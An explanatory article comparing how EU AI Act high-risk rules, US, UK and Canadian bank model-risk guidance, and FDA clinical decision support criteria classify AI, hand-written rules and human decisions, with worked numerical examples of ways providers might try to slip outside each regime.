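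### Claiming an exemption

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before putting the system on the market, it must write down the intended purpose, the listed use, the exemption it relies on and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement in July 2026 but removed two items from the form.

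In return, the provider and its customers are exempt from all the high-risk duties. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The database shows authorities where to look, but it only records providers who accept that their system has a listed use. A bank doesn't register if it concludes that its extracted rule isn't an AI system, and neither does a supplier that decides its product has no listed purpose. There is no public record of these conclusions, though they are at least as easy to get wrong as an exemption.

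### Splitting a pipeline into parts

A provider could also try to divide one sensitive system into several that look harmless. For example, a hiring product might use separate modules to extract facts from CVs, group similar candidates, compare each group with past hires and sort the list. The provider could describe each module as procedural or preparatory, even though together they determine who gets an interview.

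The draft guidelines would stop this. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A module loses its exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that reads CVs, looks up candidates online and drafts a shortlist would be one high-risk system. Booking a meeting room for the interviews would probably stay outside that system, since it doesn't affect which candidates are chosen.

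A part can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence an individual case. This condition is hard to apply when learned and hand-written parts are combined. Suppose an AI tool reads payslips and copies the income into a form, and a loan committee's hand-written rule then disqualifies anyone whose debts exceed 45 percent of that income. The tool turns unstructured data into structured data, which is an example of a narrow procedural task in recital 53. But it also feeds the refusal, since a misread digit could disqualify someone who meets the limit.

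The draft's rule on combinations refers to "several AI systems", but this pipeline has only one, because the committee's rule is not an AI system by itself. The bank could argue that the AI merely copies a number and that the decision comes from human-written rules. This seems fair as long as the tool only copies, since anyone can check the number against the payslip and a clerk could make the same mistake. If the tool instead rates each applicant's job as "stable" or "unstable", it makes the judgement that the rule then applies, and it is also profiling the applicant.

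| Lending pipeline | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A committee's rule refuses applicants with debts above 45 percent of income | Not an AI system |
| The same rule, extracted from a trained model | Probably a high-risk AI system |
| An AI tool copies income from payslips, and the committee's rule decides | Unclear, but arguably exempt |
| An AI tool rates jobs as stable or unstable, and a hand-written rule decides | High-risk, with no exemption because of the profiling |
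| A model scores applicants, cutoffs sort them and an officer decides the close cases | High-risk, with no exemption because of the profiling |

### Is whole-system assessment too broad?

Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, finds that the draft covers more than the original Annex III text suggested at first glance. The legal commentary *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) points out that assessing parts jointly could materially change how the exemptions apply. The payslip tool illustrates this. Because almost everything in a pipeline feeds the final decision somehow, a strict authority could deny the procedural exemption to any tool whose output goes to another machine, leaving it mainly for tools whose output a person reads.

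The commentator p4sc4l, in *EU's Draft High-Risk AI Guidelines*, calls the draft's rule crucial because providers could otherwise break up a sensitive system. Dwork and Ilvento's results about combining fair components also support the rule. If every module in the hiring product were exempt, nobody would have to test the ranking that affects applicants. Modulos also accepts that many support tools stay outside the high-risk class if they do not evaluate individuals, influence the substance of decisions, profile people or serve a safety role.

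The complaint that the rule is vague is harder to answer. Under Recital 53, a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, but the recital sets no threshold for how large or frequent an effect must be. A provider could measure a component's effect by rerunning 1,000 past cases with and without its output, or with its typical errors added. If mistakes by the payslip tool changed three decisions and the "stable" rating changed 150, the provider would have good evidence for treating them differently. If the final guidelines recommended such a test, even without a pass mark, providers could support their written assessments with measurements.

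Companies may not have to wait long for the final guidelines. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The text was apparently still a draft at the start of December. The final version won't bind courts, though authorities will probably start from it.

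### Safety components, and what happens when the AI fails

The product route into the high-risk class works differently. An AI system qualifies if it is a regulated product itself, or a safety component of one, and if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The July 2026 amendments defined a safety component more precisely. It is a part that meets either of these tests:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
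- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The amendments add that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore has some control over the result of the first test, because it chooses the purpose, but it can't change the result of the second by describing the system differently.

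In its May draft, the European Commission quotes the older definition but interprets it in much the same way, and it illustrates the failure test with two household systems. One AI system makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety purpose, but the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. The other plans heating times around a household's habits. It is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a high bill.

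Because of the condition about the appliance's design, the same AI can pass the test in one boiler and fail it in another. Suppose it sets the mixture of air and gas. In the first boiler, the burner uses whatever mixture the AI sets. The second has a fixed limit on the mixture and a sensor that closes the gas valve if carbon monoxide builds up, so a bad setting normally only stops the heating, even though the AI's weights are the same in both boilers.

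"Normally" needs a number, though. As an invented example, suppose a million of these boilers are in use, the AI produces a dangerous setting once every 100 years in each, and the shut-off fails one time in 1,000.

| Design | Dangerous settings a year | Settings that the boiler fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| No shut-off | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Independent shut-off | 10,000 | 10 |
| Shut-off that shares a faulty sensor with the AI | 10,000 | Anywhere between 10 and 10,000 |

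The Commission says danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft doesn't specify how frequent dangerous events must be. Ten such events a year across a million homes would be more than theoretical, yet the yearly risk in each home would be one in 100,000. To argue that the danger is only theoretical, a manufacturer would have to use the boiler's architecture and an analysis of how its parts can fail, and show that the AI and the shut-off don't depend on the same sensor.

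If the shut-off is an AI system, it is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. If it is a simple hand-written rule or a mechanical valve, the AI Act doesn't apply to it because it isn't AI, so the boiler can end up with no high-risk AI. This isn't evasion if the shut-off works, because it removes nearly all of the danger, and the law on gas appliances still covers the whole boiler.

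So a hand-written rule can take a boiler's AI out of the high-risk class, but not a bank's credit model. The difference makes sense because engineers can describe a dangerous gas mixture in advance and block it, whatever the AI does. Nobody knows at the time of a credit decision whether a refusal is wrong, so a bank can't write a rule that blocks wrong refusals.

The heating planner's status can change in the other direction. The Commission accepts that a smart thermostat would be a safety component if its failure could cause more than discomfort. In a poorly insulated house in January, switching the heating off for three days might endanger a frail person. A rule that keeps the temperature at or above 16 degrees would remove most of that risk, and the manufacturer's argument that the planner is not high-risk could depend on that rule.

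The requirement for an outside assessment also narrows this route. For example, an assessment that the law requires only because of radio interference no longer counts. But a manufacturer can't avoid high-risk status by using the option to follow official standards and assess its own product.

The European Parliament and Council moved industrial machinery to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. A camera system that stops a robot arm when somebody steps too close will therefore have to meet those requirements under that law.

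### When the high-risk rules start

The rules for the uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by the later date. Companies are waiting for technical standards as well as guidelines. If a system conforms to an official standard, the law presumes it meets the corresponding requirements. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month.

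The high-risk rules apply to systems placed on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers all copies of the same type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of its lending software in November 2027 can go on selling copies of the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

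This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, even when a change would make it safer. It will also lead to arguments about what counts as a design change. A bank that lowers its refusal cutoff, as the manager did in the loan example, may say the design is the same because only one number has changed, even though a loan officer no longer reviews some applicants.

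## What counts as a model under bank guidance, and what happens to the rules around it?

A bank that lowers its refusal cutoff may also have to justify the change to its supervisor. Bank supervisors focus more on the bank than on the applicant, because a bank can fail if it relies on bad estimates of who will repay. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued general guidance on models in 2011. The Federal Reserve's version is called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same text in 2017, and all three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026.

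### Model risk and its controls

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rely on wrong or misused model outputs. The 2011 text, reproduced in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), attributes this risk mainly to errors in the model or the use of a sound model for the wrong job, as when a bank prices mortgages with a model built on car loans.

Banks apply several controls:

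- An inventory lists each model, its purpose, any limits on its use and who is responsible for it.
- Validation checks whether the design makes sense, the data suit the purpose and the code works.
- "Effective challenge" means criticism from people who know the subject, did not build the model and have enough standing to force changes.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened.
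- Monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and the economy change.

Outcomes analysis is the most concrete of these. Suppose a credit model gives each of 1,000 approved borrowers a 5 percent chance of default. The bank should expect about 50 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, chance alone will rarely push the number above 64. If 90 default, either the model is wrong or something has changed, such as the local economy. The bank can't run this test on applicants it refused, because they had no loan to repay.

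### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

SR 11-7 defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model had three components: an input component that delivered data and assumptions, a processing component that turned them into estimates, and a reporting component that translated the estimates into useful business information. The agencies wanted banks to validate all three.

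A model in this sense includes much more than a set of weights. In the loan example, it also includes the feed of payment histories and the screen where the officer reads the score. If the screen shows "refer to officer" instead of 0.08, the cutoffs that produce that message are arguably part of the reporting component, and so part of the model.

The new definition in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers only a "complex" quantitative method, system or approach. It omits the earlier passage on three components. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that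 scores borrowers, are still covered.

The word "deterministic" does little to separate rules from models, since a finished credit model also gives the same score to the same application every time. The distinction depends more on whether the software is based on a theory, which is hard to judge. A program that blocks applicants under 18 carries out a legal requirement and is clearly not a model. But a loan committee that refuses anyone with debts above 45 percent of income believes that heavily indebted people default more often, which is an economic theory of a sort. If that is enough, the exclusion covers hardly any lending rules. The agencies probably meant a more formal theory, but they don't say how formal.

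### How much force the guidance has

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank would therefore not be criticized merely for having no model inventory, but its supervisor could object if it also lent $2 billion using a model that nobody had tested.

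The agencies expect the new guidance, SR 26-2, to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to matter to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. The FDIC's version of the old guidance, SR 11-7, generally exempted only banks below $1 billion. SR 11-7 told banks what they "should" do, including reviewing every model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 mostly describes "sound practice" and lets the timing vary.

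The agencies argue for flexibility because a practice that works at one bank may be useless at another, and an annual review of a trivial model does waste a validator's time. But bad lending often looks profitable until the loans go wrong, so a supervisor who must first show an unsafe practice may get involved late. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

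### How far the guidance reaches past the output

Although SR 26-2 starts from the model, it also covers how the bank uses the output. The agencies tell banks to consider a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. A scorecard used to choose who gets a marketing letter needs less checking than one used to approve $5 billion of mortgages, even if the two have identical weights. An accurate model can still carry high risk if the bank misuses it, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use separately.

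Banks should also look at models together. If the same house-price forecast feeds the models for approving mortgages, predicting losses and setting capital, and that forecast is too optimistic, all three will be wrong in the same direction. Reviewers who validate each model separately could accept the forecast as a reasonable input and miss the combined effect.

However, SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse *financial* consequences. If the bank that wrongly refuses 80 applicants a month loses $500 of profit on each, it loses $40,000 a month, which a bank with $30 billion in assets would barely notice. The refused applicants have to rely on other laws.

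The guidance also covers vendor products. A bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but the agencies still describe understanding the product, validating it and monitoring its results as sound practice. This would help with an update like the one in the hospital example, which halved every score but kept the ranking the same. A bank that compared the scores of the same 1,000 applicants before and after the update would see the problem the same day, whereas waiting for defaults could take a year.

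### Overlays and overrides

An overlay is an adjustment people make to a model's estimate. Say a model predicts that a bank will lose $100 million on its mortgages next year. Managers expect the economy to recover, so they subtract $30 million and set aside $70 million. If losses reach $100 million, the model was right and the overlay caused the $30 million shortfall.

Overlays are often sensible, because a model fitted to past data does not account for a factory that closed last week. But they also let a bank move a doubtful judgement out of the model. If the managers had put their optimistic forecast inside the model, the validators would have tested it as an assumption. SR 26-2 mentions overlays as one response to a model that has stopped performing well, but gives little guidance on how to check them.

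Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, is much more specific in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also called SS1/23. Banks must be able to explain each adjustment and have it independently reviewed, with more important adjustments reviewed in more depth. They should show decision-makers the results with and without the adjustment, so in this example the board would see both $100 million and $70 million. A bank that keeps making the same adjustment should consider whether the model needs rebuilding.

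An override changes the result in an individual case. SR 11-7 called for banks to track overrides and their outcomes. For instance, officers might approve 200 applicants above the refusal line. If the model predicts that 11 percent of them will default and only 6 percent do, the officers seem to be using information that isn't in the model, and the bank should find out what it is. SR 26-2 drops the passage on overrides, although a bank could still examine them as part of its monitoring.

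### Calling it a tool, or turning it into rules

The simplest way for a bank to avoid the guidance is to call a model a "decision tool" and leave it out of the inventory. The new label doesn't change whether the software is a model, because the definition depends on what the software does. But the bank compiles its own inventory, so someone has to check it for omissions. SR 11-7 assigned that check to internal auditors. SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice and doesn't mention the check.

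A points-based scorecard is a harder case. Analysts fit a statistical model to past loans and turn it into a table, with perhaps 40 points for five years at the same bank and 25 for owning a home. A clerk can then add up the points in a spreadsheet, which a bank could call simple arithmetic. The condition in the agencies' sentence that there be no theory behind the design clearly applies to rule-based software, but it may not apply to arithmetic. If it doesn't, a statistical scorecard might not count as a model because its last step is addition. The agencies probably didn't mean this, since credit scoring is a standard use of bank models. They could fix it by repeating the condition for arithmetic.

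A bank could also extract if-then rules from a fitted model, as in the EU example of the 45 percent debt limit. This shouldn't exempt the rules from SR 26-2, because their design relies on statistical theory even if the program that applies them contains no statistics. The bank has a better argument if it reduces a model with 200 variables to a table with six rows, because the result may no longer be "complex".

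To tell whether that is evasion, a validator could run 10,000 old applications through both the model and the table. If the decisions match on 9,800, the table has inherited nearly all of the model's mistakes, including any bias in the old data. But the table is short enough for a loan officer to read and notice a silly rule, which lowers the risk somewhat if someone does read it.

### Rules and models in anti-money-laundering monitoring

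Banks' systems for detecting money laundering mix rules and models in one pipeline. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals often split a large sum into smaller deposits. A typical hand-written rule might flag any account with three cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in a month. Many of these alerts are false, so a bank may train a model to score them and close the least suspicious. Investigators review the rest and report suspicious customers to the authorities.

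Suppose criminals are laundering money through 200 of a bank's accounts. In one month, the rules generate alerts on 2,000 accounts. The model closes 1,200 of these alerts, and investigators review the other 800.

| Stage | Laundering accounts that reach it | Missed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 200 | 80 |
| Scoring model | 120 | 12 |
| Investigators | 108 | 18 |

The bank reports 90 of the 200 guilty accounts and misses 110. The rules cause 80 of those misses because they never produce an alert for those accounts, and the model can't score an account without an alert. A validator who tests only the model leaves out those 80 accounts, so the model appears to perform well, keeping 90 percent of the guilty accounts it scores.

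Whether SR 26-2 covers those rules depends on how they were designed. If an investigator chose $8,000 from experience, the rule is probably outside the guidance. It is arguably inside if an analyst chose the same figure by studying the distribution of past deposits, because the design then has statistical theory behind it, even though the rule flags the same accounts. A bank that bought its rules from a vendor may not know how the figure was chosen.

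The agencies issued a separate statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems in 2021, but they withdrew it along with SR 11-7, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks now have to rely on the general definition of a model. A bank would do better to ignore the distinction between models and rules and test both. No bank knows the true number of laundering accounts, but it can lower the limit from $8,000 to $7,000 for a sample of accounts and have investigators review the extra alerts. If they find many real cases, the $8,000 limit is too high.

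The gap matters less here than it would in lending, because banks have a legal duty to monitor for money laundering and report it. Supervisors can penalise a bank whose monitoring breaks the law, whatever mix of rules and models it used. SR 26-2 also treats models that help meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, so at least the scoring model should get a thorough review.

### Replacing a scorecard with a language model

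A bank could have a language model read an application and the attached bank statements, then return "8 percent". The estimate serves the same purpose as the old score and leads to the same refusal. The system would probably have counted as a model under the 2011 definition, because it uses statistical techniques to turn data into a quantitative estimate. SR 26-2 excludes it because it is generative AI.

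Of all these redesigns, this one falls most clearly outside the guidance, and it may well raise the risk. The bank would be replacing a formula that its validators can inspect with a system whose answers can change with the wording of a prompt. The agencies excluded this technology because it is new and changes fast, which is a good reason to adapt the old tests but a poor one for having no guidance on a credit decision. The bank gains little legally, though, because SR 26-2 is unenforceable anyway and unsafe lending is still unsafe whatever tool the bank uses. The agencies also say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

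The exclusion is narrower if the language model supplies only part of the answer. If it estimates an applicant's monthly spending from bank statements and passes the figure to an ordinary credit model, the credit model is still covered. A model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, so validators have grounds to check the spending estimates too.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have done so. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79 percent of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion mark. In September the regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners,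 as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a recent executive order's term for AI, and the framework deals with ordinary business such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 left out.

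SR 26-2 classifies software by the kind of method it uses. The test the OCC suggests in the framework is much better for agents. It classifies a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

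Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank may record which data an agent can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in. It also says that examiners may distinguish between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who watches the system and can intervene. This distinction would help with a payments agent, because someone who watches 10,000 transfers a day can't study each one, and stopping the agent doesn't bring back money already sent.

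Almost everything in the OCC's framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. It creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not supervise state-chartered ones. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's framework partly addresses that complaint, but a court could not enforce anything in it.

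### Britain and Canada

SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, except that the output can be qualitative. A system that returns "high risk" instead of a number such as 0.08 can therefore be a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) summary says the principles apply "regardless of technology", so a language model that rates borrowers would not be exempt.

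Under the British text, a bank should also consider applying the relevant parts of its model controls to hand-written rules that are complex and have a material effect on business decisions. Simpler rules should still have sound, documented management controls. The authority included rules because it says they are becoming far more complex and statistical. The draft drew objections for including them, according to PwC, but the authority kept them.

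A large set of money-laundering rules would probably meet both conditions, wherever the $8,000 limit came from. The committee's 45 percent debt rule would not, because it is simple, even though it could lead to thousands of refusals. "Consider" is also a weak requirement, since a bank that considers the matter and does nothing has arguably complied, although it would have to defend that decision to its supervisor.

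*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. It defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions, or of statistical techniques including AI, that processes data to generate results. The committee's debt rule seems to fit, since it applies a judgement to income and debts and produces a result. The same rule extracted from a trained model also seems to fit, so a Canadian bank would gain nothing by losing the records of where the rule came from.

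| | SR 11-7 (withdrawn) | SR 26-2 | UK, SS1/23 | Canada, E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Any results |
| Hand-written rules | No express exclusion | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory is behind them | Model controls to be considered if complex and material | Apparently included, then sorted by risk |
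| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exemption | Included |
| Main audience | Banks generally | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with approved capital models | All federally regulated institutions |

Financial firms told OSFI, the Canadian regulator, that its definition of a model was too broad. In its published replies, OSFI said it had kept the definition "intentionally broad". Firms also asked about low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI left them to set the risk rating according to how they use the model, and added that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm. It made no exception for vendors that refuse to share documentation, and said a review of a vendor's model should include any other models that feed into it.

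E-23 also handles changes to the wrapper better. The modifications that should prompt a review include changes to a model's "supporting operational components", and the refusal cutoff that the manager lowered in the loan example could well be one of those components.

Under such a broad definition, a bank may have thousands of models, most of them harmless, so OSFI lets institutions exempt those with negligible risk from the full set of controls. A bank that wants to avoid the work will therefore argue about the rating instead of the definition, and it assigns the rating itself. But OSFI expects the bank to record the name, owner, developer, origin and risk rating of every model it identifies, including exempt ones, and to have a robust process for approving exemptions. An examiner can then pick exempt models and ask for the reasons. Under SR 26-2, a bank that decides its software isn't a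 model has no comparable record to show.

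## Where does medical device law draw the line between software and the clinician's decision?

American medical device law treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, whether it runs on learned weights or hand-written rules. A neural network that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device, and so is a checklist of three vital signs that sets off the same alarm. Under bank guidance, by contrast, much depends on whether the software counts as a model.

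The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and makers of riskier ones generally need its permission before selling them. The FDA decides separately whether each software function, meaning each distinct purpose of a product, counts as a device. If a hospital's record system books appointments, stores charts and warns about sepsis, only the warning would be a device function.

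### The four criteria

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software function from the definition of a device, including some that help health professionals make decisions. Under the U.S. Code, decision support is exempt only if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them.

| Criterion | What it looks at | Meets it | Fails it |
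|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system | Inputs | A potassium level in a lab report | A heart-rhythm waveform |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Inputs | Symptoms, diagnoses, treatment guidelines | Genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
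| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Output and user | A ranked list of glaucoma treatments | An instruction to start a particular stroke drug; any advice to patients |
| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software | The clinician's ability to check | Treatment options for kidney failure, matched to published guidelines | A sepsis alarm |

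None of these criteria depends on how the software works internally or how often it is right. At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it lets a professional review the basis for its advice.

Whether software meets the first two criteria can depend on how often measurements are taken. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two. It treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs from separate appointments. A vendor could therefore change its software's legal status by feeding it more frequent readings, even if the model's weights stay the same.

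For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the software's inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and show what is known and missing about the patient. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software is a device even though it meets the other three criteria and the decision isn't urgent, because doctors can't see which inputs it used, whether its training and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most. The maker could apparently take it out of the device definition by disclosing this information, without changing the model's weights. Disclosure would lower the risk if it led doctors to correct the software's advice, for example when they see that it ignored an earlier biopsy.

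Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however much its maker discloses, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's suggestion. The FDA also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

### When the software gives only one answer

Until this year, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Covington, developers seemed to need a list even when a patient had only one sensible treatment. The agency still reads the third criterion that way, but it now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse the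 policy without Congress. Covington points out that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

The FDA explains the limits with pairs of similar products.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce | The FDA regulates | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Time to check |
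| Drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | Input |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Time to check |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Time to check, and input |

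A doctor who sees a high long-term risk can compare the patient's blood pressure with the guidelines and discuss medication next week, but one who learns that a patient may have a heart attack tonight has to act on the prediction or ignore it. However, an FDA official said at the town hall that some predictions about the next 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion, depending on how urgent the decision is.

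The radiology pair makes sense for a similar reason. If a radiologist reports an 8-millimetre nodule and the software summarises it as 5 millimetres, anyone who compares the two texts will spot the error. If the software measures the nodule itself and gets 5 millimetres, somebody has to open the scan and measure again to find the error. The same language model might be able to do both jobs, in which case its legal status would depend on whether the surrounding software gives it the image.

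The criteria for exemption don't depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs based on clinical studies, for a doctor who has time to read those studies. A bad choice of drug could kill the patient, but the law relies on the doctor to catch the mistake.

### Changing a product after clearance

When a product combines exempt functions with regulated ones, the U.S. Code bars the FDA from regulating the exempt function as a device, but the agency may assess how that function affects the device function. For example, if a records screen rounds a newborn's weight from 4.6 kilograms up to 5 before passing it to a dose calculator, the dose comes out about 9 percent too high. The FDA can consider that error when it reviews the calculator.

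If the maker changes the device function, it must generally make a new submission when the change affects the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that its maker retrains often, this could mean a stream of submissions. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, which the FDA reviews along with the original product. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the December 2024 version, the FDA asked for three parts:

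- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests keep the device safe

The maker can then release any change that fits the description and follows the protocol. Plans can cover software that updates itself as well as updates that people make. If the maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to have it seized.

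Whether a new threshold counts as a change depends on its effect. In the earlier hospital example, moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one raised the number of missed cases from 100 to 250 out of 500 deteriorating patients. Unless its plan covered this change, a manufacturer would very probably need a new submission, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

The pass marks in a plan need to apply to the alerts. If the plan allows retraining whenever the new model ranks patients at least as well as the old one, the vendor update that halved every score would pass, and the hospital would miss the extra 150 patients. If the plan instead required the alert to catch at least 78 percent of deteriorating patients at the threshold in use, the update would fail because it catches only 50 percent.

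The law is less clear when the hospital, rather than the manufacturer, changes the threshold. If the manufacturer sells an alert with an adjustable setting, a choice within the permitted range is probably ordinary use that nobody has to report to the FDA, but that doesn't make patients any safer. The manufacturer could at least test the alert across the whole range and tell hospitals how many patients it would miss at each setting.

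A plan could also let a product change a great deal from what the FDA first reviewed. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, and a competitor might want to compare its product with the changed version. The law requires a comparison with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission.

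### Ways round the criteria

A maker could present a list of options while steering doctors to one of them. Suppose software gives antibiotic A a score of 97, B a score of 2 and C a score of 1. The third criterion normally allows a ranked list like this, but few doctors would choose B. Because of enforcement discretion, makers no longer need to do this where A is the only appropriate drug. They still have an incentive to do it where several drugs would be appropriate and they want doctors to use a particular one.

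The FDA exempts software from device regulation only if it is not intended to replace or direct a professional's judgement. Software that gives doctors a ranked list of drugs could fail this requirement even if it meets the others. To check, testers could put a wrong drug at the top of the list in 100 trial cases. If doctors choose that drug in 85 of them, the list works as an instruction.

A maker could also claim that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation when in practice they can't. It might attach a 30-page explanation to software that doctors consult for 90 seconds. The FDA warns against information overload and says some developers may need to test their products with users. But in March its officials had no specific recommendations on what such a test should show.

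Planted errors would work here too. The claim is credible if doctors notice 80 of 100 recommendations that fail to account for a patient's kidney disease, but if they notice only ten, they are relying on the software, regardless of its label. Language models make this test more important because they can write a persuasive explanation for almost any recommendation. A doctor can confirm that a cited guideline is real and still not notice that the model did not use the latest blood test.

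A vendor could also stretch the time window by relabeling a model that predicts heart attacks in the next 24 hours as a 30-day risk score, although it would flag many of the same patients. This shouldn't work if the product still sends its score to emergency doctors, since the FDA considers how quickly doctors have to decide. A version that only posts the score in the patient's record for doctors to find would be harder to classify.

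Developers can get around the first criterion, which denies the exemption to software that analyses images, by splitting the pipeline in two. Once a cleared device has analysed an image, the FDA generally treats the result as "medical information", provided people use the device as its labelling directs. A second company can then feed that result into software that makes recommendations and claim the exemption for that software.

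Suppose a cleared detector finds 90 of 100 lung cancers on scans. An exempt recommender then reads the detector's reports and suggests follow-up options, but it suggests a late appointment for nine of the 90, so only 81 patients get timely care. The FDA has reviewed the evidence for the detector's performance, but nobody has to measure how many patients get timely care. Selling both parts as one product wouldn't change this. The rule on multiple functions lets the FDA assess the exempt function's effect on the device, but the recommender runs after the detector and doesn't affect it.

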